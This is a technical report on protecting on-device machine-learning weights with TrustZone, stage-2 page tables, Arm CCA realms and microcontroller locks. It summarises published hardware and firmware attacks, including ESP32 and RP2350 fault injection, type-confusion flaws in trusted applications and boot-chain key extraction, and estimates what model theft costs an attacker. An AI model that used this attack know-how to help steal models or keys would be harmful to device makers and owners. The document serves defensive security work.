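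The NPU keeps its normal driver. For a protected job, the monitor moves the driver's code and data into a sandbox with its own stage-2 table, and blocks Android from accessing them and the NPU's control registers. The NPU can then read and write only Flex-Mem, so it can't copy weights into Android's memory. Each switch takes 0.21 ms. Unlike ASGARD's handover, the switch that Wu and colleagues describe doesn't include a reset, so a phone maker would need to ensure that no weights stay inside the NPU.

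FlexServe also turns off stage-2 translation when nobody has used a protected model for a while. The EL3 part of the monitor first records a hash of the EL2 part, including its page tables. Android could alter the EL2 part while translation is off, so before the next protected job, the EL3 part checks the hash and turns translation back on, which takes about 3 ms.

Wu and colleagues considered using protected virtual machines instead, but argued that a guest operating system would take up extra memory and that the virtualization overhead would continue while the model was idle. FlexServe doesn't use a guest, but its trusted application needs the device maker's signature, and its monitor adds about 4,500 lines of highly privileged code.

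### How much faster FlexServe is

Wu and colleagues tested 8-bit models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the NanoPC-T6 board. Their plain baseline ran the model on the main processor in contiguous secure memory. The optimised baseline added the NPU and overlapped loading with computing, but still needed contiguous memory.

| Test | Speed-up over the plain baseline | Speed-up over the optimised baseline |
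|---|---|---|
| Single models, nothing cached | 7.15× | 1.85× |
| Groups of models, 4 GB cache | 8.84× | 2.53× |
| Agent workflows using several models | 14.15× | 2.94× |
| Reported overall average | 10.05× | 2.44× |

Wu and colleagues describe the overall figures as average speed-ups in time to first token, and both match the simple average of the three rows above them. But the agent tests include the time that earlier models in a workflow spend generating their full answers. The paper also calls 2.53× a maximum, not an average. If that is right, the overall speed-up over the optimised baseline is below 2.44×.

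The first row is the cleaner comparison, but FlexServe's advantage there still depends on how full the phone's memory is. With no background load, FlexServe was about as fast as the optimised baseline because contiguous memory was easy to find. Once the model started answering, FlexServe generated tokens 3.01% more slowly on average than an unprotected model.

Other apps kept 97.2% of their normal performance in benchmarks that alternated with the language model. Because the benchmarks and the model didn't run at the same time, this figure mainly reflects how well the apps and the model shared memory. It doesn't measure how much a game would slow down while the assistant was answering.

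### Are page tables worth the cost?

TZ-LLM considers stage-2 page tables and rejects them. The two papers come from the same institute in Shanghai and share two authors, Jinyu Gu and Zhichao Hua, but reach opposite conclusions.

Wang and colleagues' first objection was that a second set of page tables slows down every app, even when nobody is using the model. When an address translation is missing from the processor's small cache of recent ones, the processor has to consult both sets of tables. Large pages reduce this work, but hiding scattered 4 KiB pages breaks up most of the large ones. In Geekbench tests, the slowdown averaged 2.0% and reached 9.8%. Clearing a contiguous block of memory also slows other apps, but only briefly.

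Wu and colleagues measured a similar average slowdown, 2.46%, on a different set of benchmarks. To avoid it, they turn the tables off when the model is idle. Wang and colleagues had already pointed out that this requires wiping all protected memory. That objection seems right, because Flex-Mem is ordinary memory to TrustZone and Android could read it as soon as the tables were off. A phone therefore can't remove the slowdown and also keep the weights ready for the next question. Wu and colleagues don't explain what happens to cached weights when the tables go off.

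Still, a 2% average slowdown is modest. Phones with pKVM already run Android behind a stage-2 table, so hiding the model's pages would add only part of the measured slowdown. FlexServe's off switch would be less useful on those phones, since pKVM needs its tables to protect other virtual machines.

Wang and colleagues also argued that using contiguous memory needn't cause a delay. On their board, one processor thread cleared 1.9 GB a second under heavy memory use, about as fast as storage could supply the weights, and four threads cleared 3.8 GB a second. Wu and colleagues' baseline cleared only about 1.2 GB a second. A faster baseline might have hidden much of that delay, although the extra threads would compete with decryption and the network itself. Wu and colleagues didn't test TZ-LLM, so FlexServe's measured advantage doesn't show how much faster it is than that system.

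The remaining objection is that stage-2 tables don't stop devices that access memory directly. To stop them, Wang and colleagues said, a privileged monitor would have to intercept changes to the SMMU, which adds overhead and trusted code. FlexServe's monitor does this by blocking Android from the SMMU's control registers, checking which page tables are active and removing the model's pages from them. Preparing the SMMU for 8 GB took only 1.34% longer than without protection.

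This largely resolves the complaint about speed, but the extra trusted code is unavoidable. The protection also has to cover the SMMU's page tables, because an attacker who could edit them in memory wouldn't need access to the registers. ASGARD keeps these tables in memory that only the hypervisor owns. Wu and colleagues explain this part of their design only briefly, so a phone maker should examine it closely.

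Page tables look like the better choice for a large model on a phone whose memory is usually full, especially if the phone already has pKVM. TZ-LLM's approach makes more sense on a device that has no hypervisor or rarely runs its model.

### Realms

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is an extension of its Armv9 processors that builds this kind of isolation into the hardware. It adds two worlds to the normal and secure ones. The realm world holds protected virtual machines called realms, and the root world holds the monitor at EL3. The processor checks every memory access against these rules:

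| Software in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary hypervisor in the normal world allocates memory and processor time to a realm but can't read its contents. A small program in the realm world, the Realm Management Monitor, enforces this and produces an attestation report on the realm's initial contents and the phone's firmware. Memory can move between the two worlds in small pieces, so a realm doesn't need a contiguous block.

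For a model's owner, the main improvement over pKVM is that the secure world can't read a realm, so a flaw in a fingerprint application or the secure operating system would no longer expose the weights by itself. Moon and colleagues add that CCA encrypts realm memory, which would protect a model from a device owner who attaches a probe to the memory lines.

In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) tested realms with eight models, from a 9 MB image classifier to a 1.2 GB version of TinyLlama. No compatible hardware existed, so they used Arm's software simulator and counted the instructions its processor executed. Running a model in a realm took at most 22% more instructions than running it in an ordinary virtual machine. Much of the extra work came from timer interrupts, which have to pass through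 the Realm Management Monitor before the hypervisor can handle them.

The 22% figure doesn't predict speed because the simulator doesn't accurately model caches or memory delays, and Abdollahi and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their baseline was already a virtual machine, so the figure also excludes ordinary virtualization overhead. The models ran on the main processor, and a large language model would still need a secure way to use the NPU.

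Hiding the weights also lowered the success rate of membership inference by 8.3% on average. The gain was limited because an attacker could still query the model and learn from its answers.

The Android Open Source Project already defines a protected virtual machine as one that runs in either the normal or the realm world, and Islet, a software project for CCA, has a design for moving the confidential parts of Android apps into realms. It is unconfirmed whether any phone on sale in late 2026 supports realms. An Armv9 processor isn't enough evidence of support, because phones with such processors were already on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues found no hardware to test. A developer would need the chip maker to confirm that the processor supports realms and the phone maker to confirm that its firmware enables them.

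## Protecting models on microcontrollers

Realms and protected virtual machines need a processor with a memory management unit. A microcontroller, a one-chip computer such as those in door locks and motor sensors, usually doesn't have one. *SoK: Where's the "up"?!* (Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the security of Arm's Cortex-M microcontrollers, gives typical memory sizes of several hundred bytes to several megabytes. A model that detects a spoken command or a failing bearing has to share that memory with the device's other software. Developers usually compile the model into the firmware (the device's built-in software) as constants, so anyone who copies the firmware also gets the model.

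The hardware is also cheap to experiment on. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller costs $0.80 to $1.40 depending on version and quantity, according to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. An attacker can easily afford to ruin fifty of them while practising.

### TrustZone without a monitor

Newer Cortex-M chips have a version of TrustZone called TrustZone-M. Like the phone version, it divides the system into a secure world and a non-secure world, but its implementation is mostly different.

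On a microcontroller, the address of the running code determines which world the core is in, whereas on a phone this is determined by a register bit that only the monitor can change. The chip maker fixes security labels for addresses in the implementation-defined attribution unit (IDAU), and secure software sets further labels in the security attribution unit (SAU). If the two labels for an address differ, the stricter one applies. Tan and colleagues count up to eight SAU regions on a Cortex-M33, a common core with TrustZone-M, and up to 256 regions in the IDAU.

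Non-secure code can enter secure code only through addresses labelled "non-secure callable", as *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) describes. Secure code can call non-secure code directly.

| | TrustZone on phones | TrustZone-M |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the current world | A register bit at EL3 | The address of the running code |
| How software switches worlds | Through the kernel and the monitor | By calling a guarded entry point |
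| Typical secure software | An operating system with several trusted applications | A few functions, or a larger framework |
| Where the secure data sits | Mostly in a separate memory chip | Mostly inside the microcontroller |

Direct calls are fast, but no monitor saves and clears the registers. The secure function has to do that itself, or it may leave secrets in them that normal-world code can read. Tan and colleagues also describe ret2ns, an attack that exploits the fast switch between worlds to gain higher privileges in the normal world, though that alone wouldn't expose a model in the secure world.

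A product with one protected job doesn't need a secure operating system, so it can avoid a codebase as large as Trusted Firmware-M. This open-source framework, which many makers use, has over 117,000 lines of code, about seven times as many as the secure operating system that TZ-LLM runs on. All secure code shares one environment, so a bug in the update code can expose the model.

TrustZone-M doesn't encrypt secure memory. It also has no hardware attestation, so a server has to rely on a statement from the device's software.

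### A layout for a 200 KB network

The RP2354A is an RP2350 with 2 MB of flash in the same package. It has 520 KB of working memory and two Cortex-M33 cores. The flash is still a separate piece of silicon, so its contents should be encrypted. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2: into extra time* describes a tool that encrypts software and data in flash and decrypts them into working memory when the chip starts.

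Suppose the network has 200 KB of weights, and the developer has reduced its inference code to 60 KB. The code and activation sizes are assumptions, and a real project would measure them.

| Part | Size | In storage | While running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup and decryption code | 32 KB | Secure flash, signed but not encrypted | Secure world |
| Weights | 200 KB | Secure flash, encrypted | Secure memory |
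| Code that runs the network | 60 KB | Secure flash, encrypted | Secure memory |
| Activations and stack | 60 KB | Not stored | Secure memory |
| Decryption key | 32 bytes | One-time-programmable memory | Locked after startup |
| Open application, with its drivers and input buffer | Up to 1.4 MB | Open flash | 200 KB of open memory |

The secure parts take 320 KB of working memory and leave 200 KB for the application. They also take 292 KB of flash, or 584 KB with a second copy for safe updates. With enough flash on the processor's chip, the network could read the weights directly from secure flash, which would free 200 KB of working memory.

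A classification would go like this:

1. The open application puts its sensor readings in a buffer in open memory and calls the entry point.
2. The secure function checks that the whole buffer lies in open memory. Without this check, an attacker could pass the address of the weights and have the function read or overwrite them.
3. It copies the readings into secure memory and runs the network.
4. It clears the registers and returns only the label, such as "bearing worn".

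As on a phone, the developer also has to block direct memory access to the weights. Cortex-M has no standard equivalent of the SMMU, and Tan and colleagues found that only some chip makers add their own.

With this layout, malware in the open application can query the neural network but shouldn't be able to read it. Whether the device's owner can read it depends on the chip's locks.

### Readout protection and debug locks

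The easiest way to copy a microcontroller's firmware is through its debug port, so makers offer ways to close it. STMicroelectronics calls its version readout protection. VoidStar Security's *Glitching in 3D* (2024) covers attacks on it in the STM32F4, which has three levels:

| Level | What someone with a debugger can do | Can the owner go back? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read all flash and memory | Already open |
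| 1 | Connect, but not read the flash | Yes, but the chip erases its flash first |
| 2 | Nothing | No |

Level 2 is the right setting for protecting a model, but it prevents the manufacturer from using the debug port to examine faulty units that customers return. Nordic's nRF51 and nRF52 chips have a comparable lock. The RP2350 has a flag in one-time-programmable memory that permanently disables debugging, although secure software can override it through a register.

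Many device makers don't seem to use these locks. Tan and colleagues examined 1,458 firmware samples for Nordic chips and found readback protection enabled in 32, about 2%. The true share may be higher, since a factory can set the lock while programming a chip without leaving a trace in the firmware. Still, a thief could probably read the firmware from many products without special equipment.

Locks have also failed when enabled. On the nRF51, a debugger that couldn't read flash directly could still extract its contents by stepping through the program one instruction at a time and changing registers. Tan and colleagues report that similar protections from STMicroelectronics, NXP and Texas Instruments leak in a related way, because an observer can infer the hidden instructions from their effects. Nordic improved the lock in the nRF52, but researchers then bypassed it by briefly disturbing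 the supply voltage (CVE-2020-27211).

The same survey also describes two attacks on TrustZone-M itself. μ-Glitch used several coordinated voltage faults to leak secrets from secure memory to code outside it. UnTrustZone sped up the physical changes that stored data causes in memory cells, then recovered encryption keys and proprietary firmware from several protected chips. The layout above keeps the weights at fixed addresses while the device is on, which probably makes them easier to recover with UnTrustZone.

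### Encrypted flash on the ESP32

Many microcontrollers keep their firmware in a separate flash chip, which an attacker can remove and read. Espressif's ESP32, a cheap chip with Wi-Fi, deals with this by decrypting flash as the processor reads it. Delvaux, Mune and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Espressif's ESP32 V3*, explain the scheme. A 256-bit master key sits in the chip's fuses, and each 32-byte piece of flash gets its own key:

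key for a piece = master key ⊕ address of the piece

The symbol ⊕ denotes XOR, which combines two numbers bit by bit. Because no piece depends on another, the processor can read any part of a model without decrypting the rest. But the encryption doesn't detect changes, so if someone alters the encrypted data, the processor receives different data, and only the signature check at startup can catch it.

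In 2019, voltage glitches defeated the protections of the first ESP32, released in 2016, and one of these attacks exposed the keys stored in its fuses. Espressif released a hardened revision, the V3, in 2020. Its startup code reads important fuses several times, so a single fault shouldn't be enough to bypass its protections.

Delvaux and colleagues bypassed all of these protections with one electromagnetic pulse. They exploited how the startup code handles a checksum before it verifies the signature. By altering the encrypted flash, they could set that checksum to any value without knowing the key. The pulse then made the processor treat the value as the address of its next instruction. The chip jumped into a maintenance mode that gives access to the decrypted flash, even though its fuses had permanently disabled that mode.

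The researchers removed the metal shield from a development board and used a commercial fault-injection bench with a motorised stage. They made 3.4 attempts a second and about 2% succeeded, which gives one success every 15 seconds on average and a 98% chance of at least one within a minute. Finding the right position and timing takes much longer, but an attacker has to do that only once for each kind of board.

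Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning Bypassing Secure Boot and Flash Encryption Using EMFI* confirmed that the attack works with every protection on. No software update can fix it. Espressif told the researchers that the attack doesn't apply to the ESP32-S2, ESP32-C3, ESP32-S3 or later chips, but the researchers didn't test this.

Chips that resist this attack can still be vulnerable to others. In 2023 Kévin Courdesses, who publishes as courk, broke the ESP32-C3 and the newer ESP32-C6. He measured their power use to recover the key for the first block of flash, then used a voltage glitch to run his own code from it. The C6 has countermeasures against power measurement, but according to Hackaday's *Breaking the Flash Encryption Feature of Espressif's Microcontrollers* (2024), they barely slowed him down.

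### The RP2350 challenge

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the RP2350's one-time-programmable memory, where the layout above also keeps its key. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports five successful attacks, all of which require physical access. Four were winning entries, and the fifth came from Hextree, a security firm the company had hired.

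| Who | What they needed | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Control of the power pin for the one-time-programmable memory | Debug access that the fuses had disabled, and the secret |
| Marius Muench | A voltage glitch during a restart | The ability to run unsigned code |
| Kévin Courdesses | A home-built laser, and a chip with its back ground open | A signature check that passed unsigned firmware |
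| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | Access to a page of memory that should have been locked |
| IOActive | A focused ion beam, normally used to study failed chips | The stored bits, but only as combined pairs |

The RP2350 has detectors that halt it when they sense a glitch. Hextree found that even at their highest sensitivity, the detectors miss enough voltage glitches for an attack to be feasible, and laser and electromagnetic faults are local enough to go undetected. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) counts five attacks that break a locked chip's guarantees.

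Raspberry Pi's A4 revision, released in summer 2025, fixes all of these except IOActive's. The company advises countering that one by storing each secret bit as a pair, either 01 or 10. The ion beam shows only whether at least one bit of the pair is set, so the two pairs look identical. A developer who uses the layout above should buy the A4 version and store the key this way.

The A4 revision of the RP2350 has also been broken. On 18 September 2026, Ledger Donjon, the research team of a cryptocurrency hardware wallet maker, published *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug*. The team targeted the register that can override the permanent debug lock. They found its approximate location with a microscope that detects the faint light from switching transistors, and fired laser pulses at two nearby spots to set the bits that reopen secure debugging. They then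 recovered a secret from an A4 chip with its glitch detectors set to maximum.

This is worse for a model than the loss of one secret, because secure debugging can read secure memory, which holds the decrypted weights in the layout above. But the attack took destructive preparation and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment, so Raspberry Pi's fixes seem to have made attacks more expensive.

The encryption has held up better so far. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 for a practical way to recover the key by measuring the chip during decryption. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2: Less randomisation, more correlation*, posted about six months later, reported no winner. The company then switched off one layer of the defence to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. Six months without a winner is mildly encouraging, though $20,000 is not much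 for work that can take an expert months.

### Listening to the shared bus

BUSted, by Rodrigues, Oliveira and Pinto, describes an attack that needs only software in the open world, not physical access to the device. The processor and the memory-copying hardware reach memory over the same bus, and when both try to use it at once, one has to wait. Open code can set up copies to run while secure code is working, then measure the delays to learn when the secure code used memory.

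The attack worked on TrustZone-M chips running Trusted Firmware-M. INESC-ID, a Portuguese research institute, describes a demonstration on an imitation smart lock, and wolfSSL's *BUSted* reports a live demonstration on a Cortex-M33. Before the attack, many people assumed microcontrollers were too simple to leak information through timing, since most have no cache.

BUSted reveals the pattern of memory accesses, not the data. That pattern may expose a PIN if the code handling it uses memory differently for each digit. Most small networks read the same weights in the same order whatever the input, so the pattern would reveal the network's structure but very little about the values of its weights. The decryption key is a more likely target, and *BUSted Second Stop!* (Barbosa, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) describes early work towards attacking cryptographic software this way. In the layout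 above, decryption finishes before the open application starts, so an attacker should have nothing to time.

Chip designers can look for timing leaks before manufacture, using a method from *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023). For devices already in use, the practical defence is secure code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

### What the network is worth

Let F be the cost of developing an attack, including equipment, and c the cost of repeating it on one more device. If every device holds the same model, worth V to a thief, theft pays when:

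V > F + c

Most of the cost of developing an attack is labour. After the RP2350 hacking challenge, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimate of what laser attacks cost, and courk (2025) published the manufacturing files for his home-built set-up in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget*. Muench called his attack on the RP2350 a multi-month project. If an expert costs $15,000 a month, the parts for a laser cost $1,000 and fifty ruined chips cost $55, a three-month project costs about $46,000. Once somebody publishes the attack, the next thief might need only a few weeks.

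Expensive equipment raises F less than its price suggests. IOActive (2025) says a focused ion beam costs several hundred thousand dollars, but that an attacker could rent time on one at a university and extract the contents in days.

A network that recognises "yes" and "no" isn't worth spending $46,000 to extract, because good free ones exist. The debug lock and flash encryption protect such a model well enough, and they cost almost nothing to turn on. A network trained on ten years of records from failing turbines could easily be worth more than any of these attacks costs, so its maker should assume a determined competitor can get it.

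Training a copycat model on the device's answers may take even less effort. At ten classifications a second, an owner can collect 864,000 labelled examples in a day. The owner still needs realistic inputs, which may be hard to find for turbines but easy for speech. Where they are easy to find, stronger protection for the weights does little to help the maker.

Per-device keys are more practical on microcontrollers than on phones because the models are smaller. Encrypting a 260 KB model separately for ten million devices produces 2.6 TB of data, compared with 20 PB for the 2 GB phone model. Per-device keys don't change the inequality above, though, because an attacker who breaks into any one device still gets the shared weights.

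As on phones, they do help protect later versions, provided the maker learns which device the thief has broken and stops sending it updates.

The sum changes completely when the models differ too. Suppose a maker tunes each network to one customer's machines, and each is worth v to a thief. Stealing n of them pays only if:

n × v > F + n × c

If v is less than c, the theft is never profitable, however many devices the thief breaks. Separate keys are essential in this case, because one shared key would let the thief decrypt every customer's model after a single attack. The size of c then matters more than that of F. On the ESP32 V3, c is perhaps an hour's work, while a laser attack requires grinding open each chip.

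## Checking for software and boot flaws that expose keys

Breaking a locked microcontroller usually takes special equipment and a lot of patience. Breaking a phone may require neither, because its secure world runs far more software, and one mistake in that software can expose a key even when the hardware works as designed. What the model's maker loses depends on which layer contains the mistake. From top to bottom, the layers are the trusted applications, the secure operating system, the boot chain (the series of programs that loads the two layers above it), and the boot ROM.

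| Layer with the flaw | Stored model key | Model running in the secure world | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated trusted application | Safe if the secure operating system keeps applications apart | Safe on the same condition | Update |
| The model's own trusted application | Exposed | Exposed | Update |
| Secure operating system | Exposed | Exposed | Update |
| Boot chain | Exposed, perhaps even away from the phone | Exposed, since the key opens the same weights | Update, though a stolen device secret stays stolen |
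| Boot ROM | Exposed | Exposed | New chip |

The table applies to a phone that relies on TrustZone alone. A private key in a separate secure element should remain secret despite all of these flaws, although an attacker could still make the element use it to unwrap a model key.

### A number mistaken for an address

Trusted applications take requests from Android, so an attacker with root can send them anything. Most newer ones use an interface standardised by GlobalPlatform, an industry body, in which each request has four parameters. A parameter can be a pair of numbers or a memory buffer, given as an address and a length, and the caller sends a code for the type of each one. The application has to check that code before it uses a parameter as a buffer. Otherwise, an attacker can send a pair of numbers instead, and the application will treat one of them as a memory address.

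Busch, Mao and Payer described this mistake in their 2024 paper *GlobalConfusion* and called the resulting flaws "0-days by design" in its subtitle. The phrase is fair because the standard leaves the check to each application's developer.

*TÄMU* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) revisits one example, CVE-2023-32835. This flaw affects an application that handles copy-protection keys under Beanpod, a secure operating system on some Xiaomi phones. It let an attacker write to an address of their choice. In an emulator, Mao and colleagues turned this into a reliable way to read the application's memory four bytes at a time.

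A thief who can read four bytes per request needs eight requests to get a 256-bit model key, but about two billion to get the 7.9 GB of weights in Llama-3-8B. The thief would therefore take the key and decrypt the model file on a computer. An application can make this harder by erasing the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, but if it reloads weights for later answers, it needs to keep the key or fetch it again.

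### Seventeen new flaws

Software in a phone's secure world is hard to test from outside because the phone runs only correctly signed code there, and researchers see little of what that code does beyond log messages. Mao and colleagues avoided these limits by running trusted applications on an ordinary computer. Their tool, TÄMU, executes each application's instructions, intercepts its calls to the secure operating system, and supplies the results itself.

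This works across brands because the applications increasingly make the same calls. Mao and colleagues collected 337 applications from firmware of different years. Of those from 2015, 19% used the GlobalPlatform interface, compared with more than 55% of those from 2025. Emulating only the standard functions made 39% of the code reachable in principle. Adding ten functions specific to particular secure operating systems raised this to 90%.

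TÄMU ran 67 applications from four secure operating systems. Mao and colleagues fuzzed 30 of them, feeding in altered inputs and watching for crashes. They tested each of the 30 in five 24-hour runs at an average of about 100 requests per second, or some 43 million requests per application.

They found 17 new flaws in 11 applications, 12 by fuzzing and five while building the tool. They reproduced 11 of them on real phones. Five of the others were in applications that their test phones didn't support, and the last was an overflow too small to cause a visible crash. Three of the 17 were type errors like the one above. In another, Android could change shared memory after the application checked it but before the application used it. Most of the rest were ordinary memory errors. Two let an attacker read any address in the application, which would be enough to steal a model key if the model's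 own application had the same flaw.

All 17 were in software for phones with MediaTek chips, but that is weak evidence that other phones are safer. The fuzzing found nothing in 16 Samsung applications, but it executed only 19% of their reachable code, compared with 22% across all 30 applications. Mao and colleagues also left out Qualcomm's secure operating system and Trustonic's Kinibi, because few applications for either use the standard interface.

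Qualcomm's trusted applications need separate tools. Fan, Chang and Shie (2025), in *Qualcomm Trusted Application Emulation for Fuzzing Testing*, built an emulator for them and focused on the Widevine application. They chose Qualcomm partly because of the weaknesses listed in a 2020 survey of TrustZone flaws by Cerdeira and colleagues. Fan and colleagues point out that the survey drew on published reports, so it may have missed new kinds of flaw. TÄMU's results suggest that it could also have missed many familiar ones, such as buffer overflows.

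A trusted application that runs a language model would probably be harder to test than any of the 30 fuzzed applications, which each take a single input buffer. Mao and colleagues skipped applications with more complicated inputs because those reject nearly all random data immediately. A language model's application has to accept prompts, encrypted weights and borrowed memory from the normal world, and it keeps data from earlier requests. The one in TZ-LLM also contains llama.cpp, a large program that was not designed to handle hostile input from an operating system.

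Developers who write their own secure-world code also introduce security flaws. Niu and colleagues found insecure code, including missing input checks, in 25.3% of open-source TEE projects. Every project had at least ten stars on GitHub, a threshold that excludes many abandoned experiments. In about a third of the projects, developers also wrote their own versions of standard cryptographic functions instead of using the supplied ones, which adds opportunities for mistakes. These figures are only a rough guide to phones, because 149 of the projects used Intel SGX, a TEE for Intel processors, and 92 used OP-TEE.

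### When the key store has the flaw

KeyMint is a trusted application too, so a flaw in it can expose a phone's device keys directly. In *Trust Dies in Darkness* (2022), Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool reported such a flaw in Keymaster, KeyMint's predecessor, on Samsung's flagship phones.

Samsung's software encrypted its key blobs with AES-GCM, which is safe only if the software never uses the same starting value twice with one key. If two blobs share a key and a starting value, anyone who knows the contents of one can work out the contents of the other. Samsung let the normal world choose the starting value, so an attacker with root could make it repeat and recover keys that were supposed to stay in the secure world. Some newer phones had a safer blob format, but an attacker could still make them produce the old one.

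For a model protected by envelope encryption, a stolen private key is worse than root access alone, because the attacker can use it on any computer to unwrap the model key and the key for every later version that the server wraps for that phone.

### Old versions with valid signatures

An update replaces a flawed trusted application, but the old version still has a valid signature. Trusted application files are often in the phone's ordinary file system, where Fan and colleagues found Qualcomm's, so an owner with root access may be able to restore the old version. The attack on the Redmi phone depended on restoring an old version in this way.

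The defence is a one-way counter like the one that keeps old startup code from running. The maker has to raise it for every fix that matters. If the maker never raises it, the phone accepts every old version. Busch, Mao and Payer studied this in *Spill the TeA*, a second 2024 paper on Android phones. Their analysis uncovered rollback flaws in trusted applications, according to Mao and colleagues.

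The Redmi researchers exploited an old version of someone else's application. An attacker could reach the model key more directly with an old version of the model's own application. OP-TEE derives an application's storage key from the device's secret and the application's ID, without using the version number. Suppose version 3 of a model's application fixes a flaw that lets Android read its memory. If the phone still accepts version 2, that version derives the same storage key, decrypts the stored model key, and exposes it to Android through the old flaw.

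Deriving the key from the version as well would stop this. Protected virtual machines on Android similarly get new secrets when their code changes. The developer would then need a safe way to pass stored data to the next version. This is fairly easy for a model, since the server can wrap the model key again at the phone's request.

### One secure operating system under everything

An attacker who compromises the secure operating system also compromises every trusted application running on it. They can read the weights of a running model and any key that an application has in memory. They could also read a protected virtual machine under pKVM, but not a realm.

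Attackers often compromise a trusted application first, then use it to reach lower layers of the system. Mao and colleagues cite many attacks in which bugs in trusted applications led to control of the whole device. The number of other applications in the secure world therefore matters to a model's owner, even if the model's own application has no flaws.

Phones from the same brand can run different secure operating systems. Mao and colleagues count seven on Android phones, plus Google's Trusty and a newer one from Huawei. Xiaomi has used both MiTEE and Beanpod on phones with MediaTek chips, while Samsung has used both its own TEEGRIS and Kinibi. The designs differ greatly, so finding no flaws in one phone model is little evidence that another model from the same maker is secure. A developer has to find out which system and version each supported phone uses.

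### Root keys in 45 seconds

Even a flawless secure operating system depends on the software that loads it. In March 2026 Ledger's security team demonstrated an attack on a flaw in that software. According to Android Authority's *Security researchers broke into a MediaTek-powered Nothing phone in just 45 seconds*, the team connected a CMF Phone 1 to a laptop by USB and broke its basic protections in 45 seconds, without starting Android. They recovered the PIN, decrypted the storage and extracted the secret phrases of cryptocurrency wallets.

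MediaTek's *Product Security Bulletin* (2026) describes CVE-2026-20435 as a logic error in the preloader, the program that runs just after the boot ROM. The error could reveal identifiers unique to the device, and the bulletin lists 35 affected chips. *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Ledger's explanation that the attack extracts the keys behind Android's storage encryption. An attacker can then decrypt the storage on another computer and guess the PIN there, without the phone's limit on tries. Ledger warned that other security software could also be at risk if it relies on the seed, or starting secret, that MediaTek's boot process supplies.

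A model key could well depend on that seed. Under a scheme like OP-TEE's, every storage key is derived from one secret in the chip, so an attacker who has the secret can calculate them all. They would copy the encrypted files off the phone, recover the model key on a laptop and decrypt the weights there. Running the network in the secure world wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to run it. This is an inference from how such keys depend on each other, since Ledger's demonstration concerned wallets.

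MediaTek rated the flaw "medium", and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026), the entry in Croatia's vulnerability database, gives it 4.6 out of 10. The attack is simple and the loss of secrets is severe, but the score is much lower because the attacker needs physical access. The same attack over the internet would score 7.5. A model's maker should use a score closer to 7.5, since a phone's owner who wants the model already has physical access.

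### Whose flaw, and whose update?

Ledger first linked the problem to phones that use Trustonic's TEE, Kinibi. Trustonic disputes this in Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones*, saying that the same version of Kinibi doesn't have the problem on other makers' chips and that not all MediaTek chips run Trustonic's software. MediaTek supplied the fix, so Trustonic didn't have to change its own software. Trustonic declined to confirm whether the CMF Phone 1 uses its technology.

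Trustonic has an obvious interest in saying this, but MediaTek's bulletin supports it. The preloader runs before any secure operating system. If Trustonic is right, choosing a phone with a different secure operating system wouldn't avoid the flaw.

Some reports also confuse this attack with a separate one, in which Ledger used electromagnetic pulses on the same chip. For example, VPN Central's *MediaTek Dimensity 7300 flaw can expose Android PINs and wallet data* gives electromagnetic fault injection as the method used on the CMF Phone 1. The difference matters when assessing a phone because MediaTek's January fix corrects a logic error and wouldn't necessarily stop a physical fault.

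MediaTek sent that fix to phone makers on 5 January 2026 and published its bulletin eight weeks later, on 2 March. Each maker had to build the fix into its own firmware, test it and offer it to customers, who then had to install it. If a maker took longer than eight weeks, its phones were still vulnerable when attackers could read about the flaw.

An update also doesn't change a secret that the factory fixed in the chip, so an attacker who has already extracted it still has the phone's current secret. The attacker may even be able to recover the phone's attestation keys and sign a statement that the phone is healthy. A server can therefore infer from a recent patch level that the phone is probably safe from new attacks of this kind, but not whether an attacker extracted its secrets before the update.

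### Flaws in code that nobody can change

A phone maker can replace a preloader but not a boot ROM. Two public exploits have broken Apple's boot ROM since 2019. The first, checkm8, appeared that year and works on A11 and older chips. Only replacing the device fully removes the flaw. The US vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC noted that an attacker had to connect the device to a computer in a special recovery mode, and that restarting it removed the attacker's changes.

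Code that runs this early in startup can use the chip's encryption engine. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) explains that checkm8 therefore allowed people to decrypt Apple's own startup software with the GID key, which Apple builds into every chip of the same type. Attackers didn't need to read the key out of the chip, because they could make the phone use it for them. A maker that protected a model with one non-exportable key across a whole range of devices would face the same problem.

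Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026), published on 18 June, describes the second, newer exploit, which affects the A12 and A13 chips and two Apple Watch chips. The USB controller can write outside its buffer when it receives certain undersized packets. On these chips, the unit that should restrict the controller's memory access is in bypass mode during startup, so the controller can overwrite the boot ROM's working memory. This is another case of direct memory access defeating protections on the processor. The A11 is not vulnerable because its USB software resets the address after every packet, and the A14 and later chips are not vulnerable because they restrict the controller's memory access properly.

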